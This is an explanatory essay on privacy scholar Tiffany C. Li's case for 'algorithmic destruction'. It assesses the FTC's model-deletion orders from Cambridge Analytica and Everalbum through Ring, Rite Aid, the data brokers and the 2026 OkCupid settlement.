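# Tiffany C. Li on the FTC's model-deletion orders, from Cambridge Analytica to Everalbum, Kurbo and after

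## Li's argument that deleting data is not enough

Model deletion is a legal remedy that requires a company to destroy a machine-learning model because of how the company obtained the training data or used the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first ordered it in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and has used it in several settlements since. Before 2019, a company that misused personal data could expect a fine, an order to delete the data, and an enforceable agreement to change its practices, according to *The Deletion Remedy* by the Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025). The company could accept all of that and keep using a model it had built from the data.

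Tiffany C. Li is a scholar of privacy and technology law who joined Southwestern Law School in Los Angeles in 2026, according to Li's curriculum vitae (2026). Li's article *Algorithmic Destruction*, published in the SMU Law Review in 2022, was an early scholarly account of model deletion as a remedy. A standard casebook on information privacy law now includes an excerpt.

### The FTC and its orders

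The United States has no comprehensive privacy statute. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, and does much of its privacy work under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Belkadi and Jasserand (2023), in *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint*, summarize the two standards. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers. Neither standard refers to data or models. The FTC also has limited power to obtain money under Section 5, so its non-monetary remedies matter more.

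The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is narrower. It requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, and companies that violate it can face civil penalties.

Most of these cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement between the FTC and the company without a trial. The agency issues some itself, and a federal court enters others as "stipulated orders". Because the company agrees to the terms, no judge has to decide whether the FTC was entitled to demand them. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion and that no statute or regulation specifically addressed it.

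### What a model keeps

Most recent AI systems are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, software runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The company ends up with a model made of these adjusted weights. A finished model does not normally need to look anything up in its training data, so the company can erase every record and the model will work as before.

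Suppose a company collects five numbers, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and its "model" is their average, 10. The person who supplied the 30 asks for deletion, and the company removes it from its database. The stored average is still 10. Retraining, which here means averaging the four remaining numbers, would give 5, so the deleted 30 is still raising the model's value by 5.

Anyone who knows the other four numbers, and knows that there were five in all, can also use the stored 10 to recover the 30 that the company deleted. They can multiply 10 by 5 and subtract 20, the sum of the other four.

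The comparison with a large model is imperfect. The company could correct its average without starting again by multiplying 5 by 10 to get 50, subtracting 30 to get 20, and dividing by 4 to get 5. A large model may have hundreds of billions of weights, each the result of many small adjustments that depended on earlier ones, and no comparably simple subtraction removes one example. Retraining without that example does, but it is expensive. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that originally training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra about $191 million.

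The example also exaggerates the effect of a single input, since 30 is an extreme value in a set of five. One ordinary number among a million would barely move the average, and one photograph among millions may leave very little in a model. But the example understates how much a model can reveal. Nobody can recover an input from an average alone, whereas a large language model sometimes reproduces its training text word for word. In 2023 Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages from ChatGPT, and such attacks have exposed people's names and addresses.

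### From the shadow to the remedy

Li uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for the lasting imprint that training data leaves in a model after the data itself is deleted. Later writers have taken up this discussion, at page 490, more readily than any other part of the article. Computer scientists already knew of the phenomenon. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) described how information about a person may persist in a model's predictions after an organization deletes that person's data, and connected the problem to deletion rights in European and Californian privacy law. Li added the legal argument that the shadow causes a distinct class of privacy harm that existing privacy rights do not address. In a later one-sentence summary of the article, Li (2023) emphasized harm to individuals from the shadow that remains in a biased system, so the concern was always broader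 than the risk of a model leaking data.

Li next argues, at pages 496 to 498, that a right to have data deleted does not extend to the shadow. The right applies to records, so a company has done what the person asked once it erases the record, even though the model is unchanged.

How much harm remains after the data is deleted depends on what the model can still do. Wilf-Townsend, who adopts Li's term, describes two ways harm can continue. A model may disclose the deleted information, as when text was extracted from ChatGPT. It may also use what it learned from many people's data to infer someone's health, sexual orientation or political beliefs, even if it was never trained on that person's data.

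Of the two harms, disclosure fits the idea of a shadow better than inference does, because it puts a particular person's information at risk. The ability to guess a stranger's health comes from the training set as a whole, so removing one person's data usually wouldn't eliminate it. Inference is still the better argument for deleting an entire model, since nothing aimed at a single person's data would stop it.

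Li proposes "algorithmic destruction", the deletion of models or algorithms trained on ill-gotten data, as an alternative or perhaps a supplement to data deletion. It takes two quite different forms.

Li discusses two forms of model deletion. The first is a tool for regulators. The FTC investigates a company, alleges a violation and makes destroying the model a term of the settlement. Li welcomed this existing practice, calling it "one of the most revolutionary calls" the agency had made on AI (p. 501). The second is a right to model deletion within privacy law, which did not exist when Li argued for it (p. 504). It would give individuals their own claim, so they would not have to depend on an agency to bring a case. Wilf-Townsend found that no law had created such a right by 2025.

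Li's best-known claim about deterrence concerns the individual right. At page 503, Li accepts that such a right would add to companies' compliance burdens, but predicts that it could also deter them by raising the risks enough that they would take more care with data and machine learning. Both the burden and the deterrent would come from exposure to more claims. The FTC brings a limited number of cases, while an individual right would let anyone in a training set bring a claim. That exposure also helps explain why Li discusses drawbacks on the pages that follow.

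A deterrence argument for the FTC's model-deletion orders needs a different basis, which Wilf-Townsend supplies. Companies usually want data to build something with it. If a company that breaks the law loses the data but keeps the model, it keeps some or most of the benefit and can use the old model to help train the next. A large enough fine could deter just as well in principle, but a company that has paid it can keep using the model, so the fine doesn't stop ongoing harm.

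### Destruction, disgorgement and unlearning

Li treats "algorithmic disgorgement" and "machine unlearning" as other names for algorithmic destruction. Usage in the field is loose, and some computer scientists use "model disgorgement" for methods that keep the model. But Li's three terms describe different things, and the example of the average shows how much they differ.

Destruction erases the 10, so the company has no model left, however much or little the 30 contributed to it. The company may keep the general method of taking averages, and it can build a new model from data it holds lawfully. Wilf-Townsend prefers the term "model deletion" partly because an "algorithm" can include the training procedure, while these orders are aimed at the product.

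Disgorgement is an old remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up the gains of the wrong, and FTC commissioners borrowed the word. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, a 2021 article written with two colleagues, then-Commissioner Slaughter reasoned that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from an algorithm developed with it. Traditional disgorgement is more exact. Wilf-Townsend explains that it must be proportionate to the unjust gain, and that the gain must have come from the wrong. Applied to the average, it would take whatever the company earned by having a 10 when it should have had a 5, which could be the model's full value or almost nothing.

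Unlearning turns the 10 into a 5. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) gives a formal definition. Write A(D) for the model that a training method A produces from a dataset D, and D₋ᵢ for the same dataset without example i. An operation R deletes the example if

R(D, A(D), i) has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

This definition requires the corrected model to be statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the example. It compares distributions because training usually involves chance, so two runs on identical data can give slightly different weights. Retraining from scratch meets this standard, but the paper treats it as impractical, and researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. One method, described in Communications of the ACM, divides the training data into separate portions and trains a model on each. When someone asks for deletion, the developer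 retrains only the model trained on that person's data. The developer has to set this up before training begins, and deletion gets harder as models get more complex, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

Li's argument supports less than it first appears to once the two reasons for destroying a model are separated. If the harm is the shadow that data leaves in the model, a technique that removes the shadow removes the harm, and destroying the whole model is justified only if unlearning is unavailable, too expensive or impossible to check. If the aim is instead to stop a company from profiting by its own wrong, the model should be destroyed even if it retains no trace of anyone. Unlearning is also a weaker deterrent, because a company that only has to correct its model keeps nearly everything it built.

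Li and the FTC may therefore have arrived at the same remedy for different reasons. Belkadi and Jasserand looked at four of the agency's settlements and found no indication that it ordered the models deleted because they contained traces of personal data. They compare the FTC's approach to the rule in criminal procedure that excludes evidence derived from an illegal search. On that view, the illegal collection justifies deleting whatever the company made from the data, whether or not the model retains traces of it. This seems the better reading of the agency's position, and Slaughter explained it the same way.

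Belkadi and Jasserand also object that the legal scholars who rely on shadows had not cited experiments on what models contain. This objection is weaker now, because researchers extracted training text from ChatGPT within months of their criticism, and there had been smaller demonstrations before. But these results do not show that a face recognition or advertising model holds similar traces, so Belkadi and Jasserand's call to examine the particular model before deciding on a remedy is still reasonable.

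### Four tests for an order

Li's argument can serve as a standard for judging the FTC's orders, even if the agency had other reasons for issuing them. The questions below are reconstructed from that argument, but Li did not choose or word them.

- Does the order cover the model as well as the data? An order that stops at the records leaves the shadow where it was.
- Does it end the continuing harm? Deleting one copy of a model will not do so if a customer holds another, or if the company has already used the model to build a successor.
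- Does it deter? The company, and others in the same business, must expect to lose more than they would gain. An order to destroy a model that the company has already abandoned costs it very little.
- Can the people whose data went into the model invoke the remedy themselves?

No FTC consent order can pass the fourth test, because the only parties to such an order are the agency and the company. Meeting that test would require the kind of legislation Li proposed.

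## The first three orders, 2019 to 2022, and Li's reading of them

In July 2019 the FTC settled with Facebook for $5 billion. The agency alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. The case also covered Facebook's use of face recognition, but the company kept that technology. Six weeks later the FTC settled with Google and its subsidiary YouTube over data they had obtained illegally about children. They also kept the algorithms they had improved with the data.

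Both settlements passed by three votes to two, with Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissenting each time. He later objected in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) that the companies had given up none of this technology. By his analysis, Google and YouTube still profited after paying their civil penalty. If so, the penalty was too small to deter.

On July 24, 2019, the date of Chopra's Facebook dissent, the FTC used a stronger remedy in another case. It issued a complaint against Cambridge Analytica and accepted settlements with Alexander Nix, the company's chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who ran its Facebook app. After a 5-0 vote, the FTC announced that Nix and Kogan had to destroy the data from the app and any related work product. All five commissioners were therefore willing to order the destruction of models that summer, though a majority was willing to let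 much larger companies keep theirs.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica offered voter profiling to US political campaigns. Commissioner Noah Phillips wrote in *Opinion of the Commission* (2019) that its Facebook project began with a paid personality survey. Kogan's app asked each participant for access to their Facebook profile, and half refused at first. The app then promised that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected participants' Facebook user IDs. It also collected the profiles of 50 to 65 million friends of the 250,000 to 270,000 people who agreed.

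Kogan trained a model on the participants' survey answers and public "likes" to predict personality from likes alone. He used it to score their friends, who had answered no questions, and his company matched the scores to voter records. The friends were harmed by inferences from a model he had built on other people's answers.

The FTC charged Cambridge Analytica with three counts of deception under Section 5. Only one concerned the app, and it rested on the false promise about identifiable information. The other two concerned the company's claims about Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States.

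The FTC's *Final Order* of November 25, 2019, required the company to destroy the data it had collected through the app and any "work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from that data. The company had ten days from the order's effective date to do this, and thirty days to confirm it in a sworn statement. If a government agency was holding the data, both periods would start when the agency returned it. The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. The order imposed no monetary penalty.

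Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, more than a year before the complaint, and it never responded. The Commission took the alleged facts as true and decided the case itself, without a consent order. Because nobody contested the algorithm clause, the Commission did not have to defend it. Phillips argued each count of deception in some detail, but gave no specific reason for including algorithms beyond the agency's general power to prevent similar violations.

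The order could do almost nothing to deter Cambridge Analytica, since a company in liquidation has no future sales to lose. It was more useful for preventing further harm, which is a real benefit on Li's account. A company in liquidation sells its assets to pay its creditors, and a buyer might well have wanted psychological profiles of American voters. The order bound the company's successors and prohibited selling, using or benefiting from the data or anything derived from it.

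However, the order could not guarantee that every copy was gone. After news reports in December 2015, Facebook had demanded deletion, and Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections had certified that they deleted the data. Yet Phillips found that others still had the data, models based on it, or both. The FTC asked for another certificate, this time under oath, but did not require the company to publish it.

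Kogan's settlement may have mattered more than the order against Cambridge Analytica. Under their agreement, Kogan's firm kept the original dataset and licensed the personality scores to SCL Elections, which was acting for Cambridge Analytica. The firm later handed over the training data as well. But Kogan had trained the model, so an order against Cambridge Analytica alone would have missed the person most likely to have it.

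### Everalbum

Everalbum was the first company still in business to receive one of these orders. It ran Ever, a photo storage app with about 12 million installations, and sold face recognition to other businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC's *Complaint* (2021) described how the app supplied training data for that technology.

In February 2017 Ever began using face recognition to group people's photos. The feature was on by default, and users could not turn it off. In May 2018 the company started asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union for permission, but it did not ask anyone else until April 2019. Meanwhile, it told users on its help page that by turning the feature on they were "letting us know that it's ok" to use the faces in their photos. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 people who answered the request for permission said no.

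Chopra said the company took more care in the three states because of their laws on face recognition and biometric data. The company deceived users in states without such laws.

The FTC brought two counts under Section 5, one over the false impression that users controlled face recognition and the other over Everalbum's promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, and the company kept all their photos until at least October 2019.

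Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum made four training datasets by combining millions of faces from users' photos with publicly available images. It tested and discarded the technology it developed with the first two. It submitted the technology from the third, made in June 2018, to a federal standards institute for accuracy testing. The technology that Paravision sold came from the fourth, made in August 2019. For that dataset, the company took faces only from the photos of users who had turned face recognition on, in addition to the public images.

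The connection between the deception and the product was weaker than Chopra suggested when he wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The users whose photos went into the commercial product had agreed to face recognition, and the company had left deactivated accounts out of all four datasets when it compiled them. Neither count alleged that the training was itself a violation.

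A better argument for the forfeiture, though the FTC did not make it a separate count, is that users had not obviously agreed to let their photos train a product for security companies. The prompt they accepted offered to create albums of them and their friends and did not mention such training. The FTC addressed this gap for the future by requiring Everalbum to disclose every purpose separately from its privacy policy and obtain express consent before training face recognition on a consumer's biometric data.

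The deletion clause applied regardless of which users had consented. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2021) defined Affected Work Product as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. Everalbum had to destroy all such work product within 90 days of the final order and confirm under oath that it had done so. The FTC approved the final settlement 4-0. The order is dated May 7, 2021, so the deadline was August 5.

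Everalbum paid no penalty, which Chopra called "unfortunate". The FTC could not seek one for a first violation of this kind because it had never written its position on deceptive data practices into a formal rule. Deletion was therefore the main sanction the agency could impose for past conduct.

More is public about compliance in the Everalbum case because the World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, asked the FTC to publish the company's compliance report without waiting for freedom-of-information requests. The FTC agreed, the group wrote in *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

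Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, filed the report on May 5, 2022. The company stated that it had confirmed the required deletions to the FTC on time and that it had not used data from Ever to train any of the technology it was selling. Its new training images came from public datasets, from employees who had agreed in writing, and from suppliers abroad whose contracts required them to obtain consent. Doug Aley, the chief executive, made these statements under penalty of perjury.

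That is good evidence that Paravision stopped selling models trained directly on Ever photos, although it comes from the company itself. The published account of the deletion is one sentence long. Aley did not explain how the company had identified the affected models, whether customers still had older versions, or whether the older models had helped in developing the new ones. A problem on any of these points could leave some of the benefit or harm in place.

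The order also does not seem to have put Paravision out of business. The company had closed Ever in September 2020. When the FTC finalized the settlement, the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. A year later, Paravision described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world in face recognition vendor tests. Replacing the old models must have cost money, but Paravision did not say how much, and it was evidently able to pay.

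### WW and Kurbo

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The app collected names, telephone numbers, device identifiers, height, weight, food intake and physical activity, according to the Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* (2022).

The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged children under 13 to say they were older. From 2014 to 2019, hundreds of users signed up as over 13 and later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, but kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies. Parents who signed up a child on the website saw a notice about data collection only if they clicked a link hidden among several others. The companies also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

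This time the legal basis was COPPA, which allows civil penalties, so the government could also obtain $1.5 million. The Justice Department filed the case for the FTC in a federal court in California, which approved a stipulated order on March 3, 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* (2022) pointed out that the FTC had not used model deletion in a COPPA case before. YouTube had kept its algorithms in a case about children's data two and a half years earlier.

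The order reused Everalbum's definition of Affected Work Product, applying it to models or algorithms made with "Personal Information Collected from Children through the Kurbo Program". A law-firm newsletter, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022), quotes the clause. WW and Kurbo had 90 days from the order's entry, or until about the start of June 2022, to destroy this material and confirm under oath that they had.

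It is unclear whether Kurbo had any models to destroy. The FTC and the Justice Department described the children's data in detail when they announced the settlement, but neither identified a model. A legal commentary on JD Supra said there was no indication of which algorithms, if any, the clause would cover. If Kurbo had none, the companies could truthfully swear to full compliance without deleting a model. Li's concern about an algorithmic shadow is serious for records as sensitive as children's weight and eating, but it applies only if a model was trained on them.

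### Continuing harm and unlawful gain

The commissioners mostly justified these orders by pointing to what the companies had gained. Chopra called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" after settlements that had let companies keep technology built with illegally obtained data. Slaughter also argued against letting companies profit from such data. On Kurbo, FTC Chair Lina Khan spoke of "ill-gotten data" and the algorithms derived from it.

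Chopra gave another reason in his statement on Everalbum, which began by calling face recognition fundamentally flawed and biased and supported moratoria on its use. This reason is closer to Li's concern with the continuing effects of a biased system on people. But the order allowed Everalbum to keep selling face recognition. It required the company to build the product from different data, and Paravision did so.

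This is a difficulty for Li's account as well as for Chopra's. The people whose photos trained the old models are better off if those models are gone. But a traveler scanned by a Paravision system at an airport may notice no difference, because the new system can do the same job. Deleting a model protects people from what it can infer about them, but perhaps only until the company trains another.

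The consent terms provide some evidence that the orders required deletion of models because the companies had built them through violations, and not only because the models carried the imprint of people who had not agreed. Everalbum could keep a user's "face embedding", a string of numbers describing a face, if the user gave express consent before the 90-day deadline. WW and Kurbo could keep a child's data if a parent consented afterwards. The deletion clauses made no such exception for models. If the imprint were the only problem, consent from everyone affected should have been enough to save a model, but later consent doesn't change how the company built it.

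This evidence is suggestive at best. A company can keep one person's embedding and delete another's, but it can't easily divide a model that way. A quarter of Ever's users refused face recognition when asked, so Everalbum was unlikely to get everyone's agreement. The FTC may have left out a consent exception for models because no company could use it.

The orders were also an incomplete way of taking back gains, because none required a company to hand over what it had already earned from a model. Cambridge Analytica's project had cost over $500,000, and Nix and the companies told Kogan that their clients were very pleased with it. The order stopped any further benefit but did not recover the proceeds. WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million, but this was a civil penalty under COPPA, not a measure of what any algorithm had earned.

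Li's article appeared in 2022, so the practice Li called revolutionary consisted of at most these three orders and the settlements with Kogan and Nix. The description fits the legal idea, because a US regulator had begun to treat a trained model as something a company could lose because of how it got the data, which goes well beyond deleting records.

It fits the practical results less well, especially on deterrence. By March 2022 the FTC had used model deletion against a bankrupt consultancy, two of its associates, a photo app company that was able to rebuild, and a diet app with no publicly identified model. A large technology company weighing its risk had more reason to look at Facebook and Google, which had paid penalties and kept their technology.

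## Orders from 2023 to 2026: where the FTC widened, softened or omitted model deletion

In August 2022, five months after the Kurbo order, the FTC asked for public comment on a possible rule about commercial surveillance, including whether it should name algorithmic disgorgement as a remedy. A rule would have warned companies that they could lose their models and let the agency seek penalties for a first violation, which it could not do against Everalbum. No such rule existed when Wilf-Townsend surveyed the law in 2025. The FTC continued to negotiate model deletion one settlement at a time, and the terms varied considerably.

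Li's article predates the settlements from 2023 onward, so any judgments of them based on its argument are not Li's own.

### Ring and Alexa

On May 31, 2023, the FTC announced settlements over two Amazon products, the Ring home security camera and the Alexa voice assistant. Amazon had to delete models under the Ring settlement but not under the Alexa one. Facebook and Google had kept their algorithms in 2019.

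The FTC alleged that Ring had unlawfully reviewed customers' home videos and used them to develop models and algorithms. A federal court entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) on June 16. Ring had 30 days to delete recordings from before March 2018 that its employees or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research. It had 90 days, until September 14, to delete face embeddings from the same period and any Affected Work Product.

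That last term was narrower than in the Everalbum and Kurbo orders. It covered only models "identified or reasonably identifiable by the Defendant" as built at least partly from the annotated recordings. "Reasonably identifiable" is an objective test, so Ring could not simply decline to look, but a company with poor records of its training data would have less to delete. The cut-off date narrowed the clause further. Amazon bought Ring in February 2018, so nearly all the recordings at issue dated from before Amazon owned the company.

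Ring's order also contained an exception that the earlier orders lacked. Ring had to destroy the models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". For Ring to use the exception, its chief executive had to certify, under penalty of perjury, which models the company was keeping and why deleting each one was infeasible.

The order does not define "technically infeasible". Erasing a file is easy, so the exception probably matters most where Ring had built an old model into a later one or into a product that it could not readily take apart. In those cases, the exception leaves the whole algorithmic shadow in place where it has spread furthest. The sworn statement partly makes up for this by giving the FTC a list of the surviving models, which would be more than the public learned from Paravision's one-sentence account of its deletions.

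In the Alexa case, the government charged Amazon with misleading users about whether it would delete their voice transcripts and location data on request. It also charged that Amazon had ignored parents' requests to delete children's data and had kept that data longer than necessary. Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty.

Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon had to delete the data that users and parents had asked it to delete. It also had to find children's profiles that nobody had used for 18 months and delete the personal information in them, unless a parent asked to keep it. After deleting information, Amazon "shall not subsequently use such information for the creation or improvement" of a "Data Product", a term that includes models. This restriction "does not limit Defendant's use of any Data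 Product created prior to" the deletion.

In the earlier example of the average, Amazon would erase the 30 and keep the 10. The ban on future training adds little to the duty to delete, because Amazon can't train on a deleted recording unless a copy survives. "Data Product" also includes predictions and other data inferred from recordings, so Amazon could apparently keep using any of those it had produced before the deletion. The clause doesn't stop Amazon from using an old model to help build a new one.

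When the FTC announced the Alexa settlement, Samuel Levine, its consumer protection director, said COPPA did not let companies keep children's data "forever for any reason, and certainly not to train their algorithms". The order applied that principle to the recordings but not to algorithms Amazon had already trained on them. The settlement still often appears in lists of model-deletion cases. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* lists it with the Ring settlement, although its description of the Alexa terms mentions only data.

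The two orders may differ because the cases challenged different conduct. The Ring case challenged the review of the videos that the company had used to develop its models. The Alexa charges mainly concerned what Amazon did after collecting the recordings, when it kept them too long or failed to honor deletion requests. A model trained on a recording before anyone asked Amazon to delete that recording was not necessarily the product of a violation, so an agency concerned with unlawful gain could have let Amazon keep the model. But this does not explain why the Alexa order also protects models trained on recordings that Amazon should already have deleted.

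Li's argument gives no reason to distinguish recordings that Amazon held lawfully when it trained a model from those it held unlawfully. Someone who asks Amazon to delete a recording wants its effects to end, and the recording leaves the same imprint on the model in either case. Of all the FTC's settlements, the Alexa order comes closest to the situation Li set out to correct, in which a company fully honors a deletion request but the model does not change.

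### Rite Aid

In its settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced on December 19, 2023, the FTC extended model deletion to a different kind of violation. Its main complaint was that Rite Aid had used face recognition carelessly on its customers.

Rite Aid hired two companies to help it build a database of "persons of interest", people it believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores. According to Progressive Grocer, the database held tens of thousands of images, along with names and any criminal background information. Many were low-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system compared shoppers' faces with the database and alerted employees when it found a match. It produced thousands of false matches, and the FTC alleged that employees acting on them had followed shoppers, searched them and accused them of shoplifting in front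 of others.

The legal theory was unfairness. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid failed to test the system's accuracy, enforce standards for image quality, train employees adequately or assess whether errors would fall more heavily on customers of a particular race or gender.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photos and videos it had used in the system and any "data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". The HIPAA Journal reported that the company had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to identify the third parties that had received them and instruct those parties to delete them too. According to the FTC, that instruction also covered algorithms and other products. A federal court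 entered the order on February 26, 2024.

The instruction to third parties to delete models addresses a problem from Cambridge Analytica, where the data and models had passed between several parties. It is weaker than a direct order against the third parties, because Rite Aid could tell a supplier to delete a model but could not force it to. Still, the instruction reached beyond the company that signed the settlement.

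Christina Lee, a privacy and technology law fellow at George Washington University, treats the case as a turning point. Lee (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, forthcoming in the UC Irvine Law Review, that model deletion has become two remedies. Data-based deletion responds to wrongdoing in how a model was made, usually illegal data collection, and rests on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Use-based deletion responds to harm that a model causes in operation, even if the developer built it lawfully. Lee compares the use-based remedy to the recall of a dangerous product.

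Rite Aid falls between the two. The alleged violation was in how Rite Aid used the system, but the deletion clause still covered models based on the data they were derived from. As Lee points out, the models derived from Rite Aid's images may not include the one it was accused of using unfairly.

A face recognition supplier usually trains its model on a large collection of other people's faces. A store then adds photos of its suspects, and the model compares each shopper with them. The supplier need not have trained the model on the store's photos. If Rite Aid's suppliers worked this way, the clause would erase the database but not the model that produced the false matches, and the supplier could keep providing that model to other shops. It was the five-year ban that protected Rite Aid's customers.

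Li's account can cover the clause the FTC wrote. If a supplier used shoppers' faces to improve its model, deleting only the images would leave their imprint, which Li calls an "algorithmic shadow", in the model. Li's concern about the harm biased systems do to individuals also fits the allegations.

Li's argument about the algorithmic shadow can't cover a true recall, because it concerns where a model came from. A company could train a face recognition model only on photos of people who had agreed to it, and the model might still misidentify innocent shoppers. Unlearning would have no ill-gotten data to remove. The case for withdrawing the model would have to rest on its error rate, how stores use it and how likely it is that it can be fixed. Li's argument gives a reason to care about the people harmed, but no test for when their harm justifies deletion.

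The order probably did little to deter Rite Aid, which had stopped using the system in 2020 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the settlement. Other retailers could learn more from it, because it showed that a company could face a ban and a deletion order for using technology bought from someone else.

Lee also reports that state attorneys general and private litigants have started to ask courts in the United States and abroad to order model deletion. The private suits come closer than any FTC settlement to the individual claim that Li proposed.

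### A school platform and the data sellers

The FTC also required model deletion from an education company and several businesses that sold information about people's movements or browsing. Lee counted at least nine settlements that required model deletion between the Cambridge Analytica order and early 2025.

| Company and date of announcement | Conduct the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete, besides data | Fit with Li's argument |
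|---|---|---|---|
| Edmodo, May 2023 | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent and used it for advertising | Models or algorithms developed with the data | Covers the shadow; weak deterrent, because Edmodo had already closed its US service |
| X-Mode, January 2024 | Sold location data that could reveal visits to clinics and places of worship | Products made from past location data, with exceptions | Covers the shadow, but some products could survive |
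| Avast, February 2024 | Promised to block online tracking while selling users' browsing histories through its subsidiary Jumpshot | Products or algorithms that Jumpshot derived from the histories | Covers the shadow; Avast had closed Jumpshot in 2020, so its $16.5 million payment probably hurt more |
| Gravy Analytics, December 2024 | Sold location data without verifying consent, and inferences about health, religion and politics | Products developed with past location data | Covers inferences as well as records; buyers may hold copies |
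| Mobilewalla, December 2024 | Kept location data from advertising auctions, including auctions it had not won | Products developed with past location data | Much the same as Gravy Analytics |

The products in the location cases were often simpler than a neural network. A typical one is an audience segment, a list of phones whose owners seem to share some trait, such as attending a church or expecting a child. Li's point is easy to see in these lists because finding the harm doesn't require extracting anything from a model. A broker can delete every coordinate that showed a phone near a clinic and still have the phone on a list of likely patients.

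The brokers' business also limits what deletion can do, because brokers sell their products to others. By the time of a settlement, advertisers and other buyers may have had the lists for years. Destroying the broker's copy stops further sales but does not retrieve the copies already sold.

According to the FTC's summary, X-Mode could keep the data and the products made from it if it obtained people's consent, or if it made sure that the data no longer identified them or revealed sensitive places. Everalbum and Kurbo had no such option for their models. If X-Mode could save a product by making the underlying data harmless, the order must have been meant partly to protect the people described in the data, not only to take away unlawful gain. That purpose is closer to Li's reasoning than the commissioners' statements about ill-gotten data are.

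### Settlements without model deletion

In January 2025, in Lina Khan's last days as chair, the FTC settled with Cognosphere, which publishes the video game Genshin Impact. The agency alleged that the company had collected children's data in violation of COPPA and misled players about the odds and cost of winning prizes. Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million and to delete children's data for which it did not obtain a parent's consent. The FTC did not ask it to delete any models. The agency had included a model-deletion clause in its COPPA settlement with Kurbo, without publicly identifying a model, but the clause had not become standard in children's privacy cases, even under Khan, the chair most associated with it.

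Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan as FTC chair that month. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC later cited the plan when it set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. That order had restricted what the company could sell but had not required it to destroy a model.

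New settlements are better evidence of a change. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported that a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney included no data deletion. They also quoted Commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Meador added that all options remained available and that a remedy had to solve the problem.

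On March 30, the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. It was the agency's first privacy case under Section 5 since Ferguson became chair, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). As in Everalbum, personal photos were used for face recognition without the users' knowledge, but here one company supplied the photos and another built the models.

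The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* traces the case to September 2014, when the chief executive of Clarifai, an AI company, e-mailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for photos. All of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, and OkCupid did not restrict how Clarifai could use the data. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed such sharing only if users had a chance to opt out, and they had none. When users later asked about Clarifai, OkCupid told them that any suggestion it had released their information was false.

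The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits the two companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal information. They must keep certain records, report on their compliance and answer the agency's questions. The order lasts 20 years. It does not require them to pay money, delete data or models, or contact Clarifai.

Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) noted that the FTC had no authority to seek a penalty for these violations. That explains why there was no fine, but not why there was no deletion clause, since the agency was under the same limit when it made Everalbum destroy its models. A better explanation is that the models belonged to Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing. Still, the agency could have followed the precedent of the Rite Aid settlement and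 asked for a term requiring OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete the photos and anything made from them.

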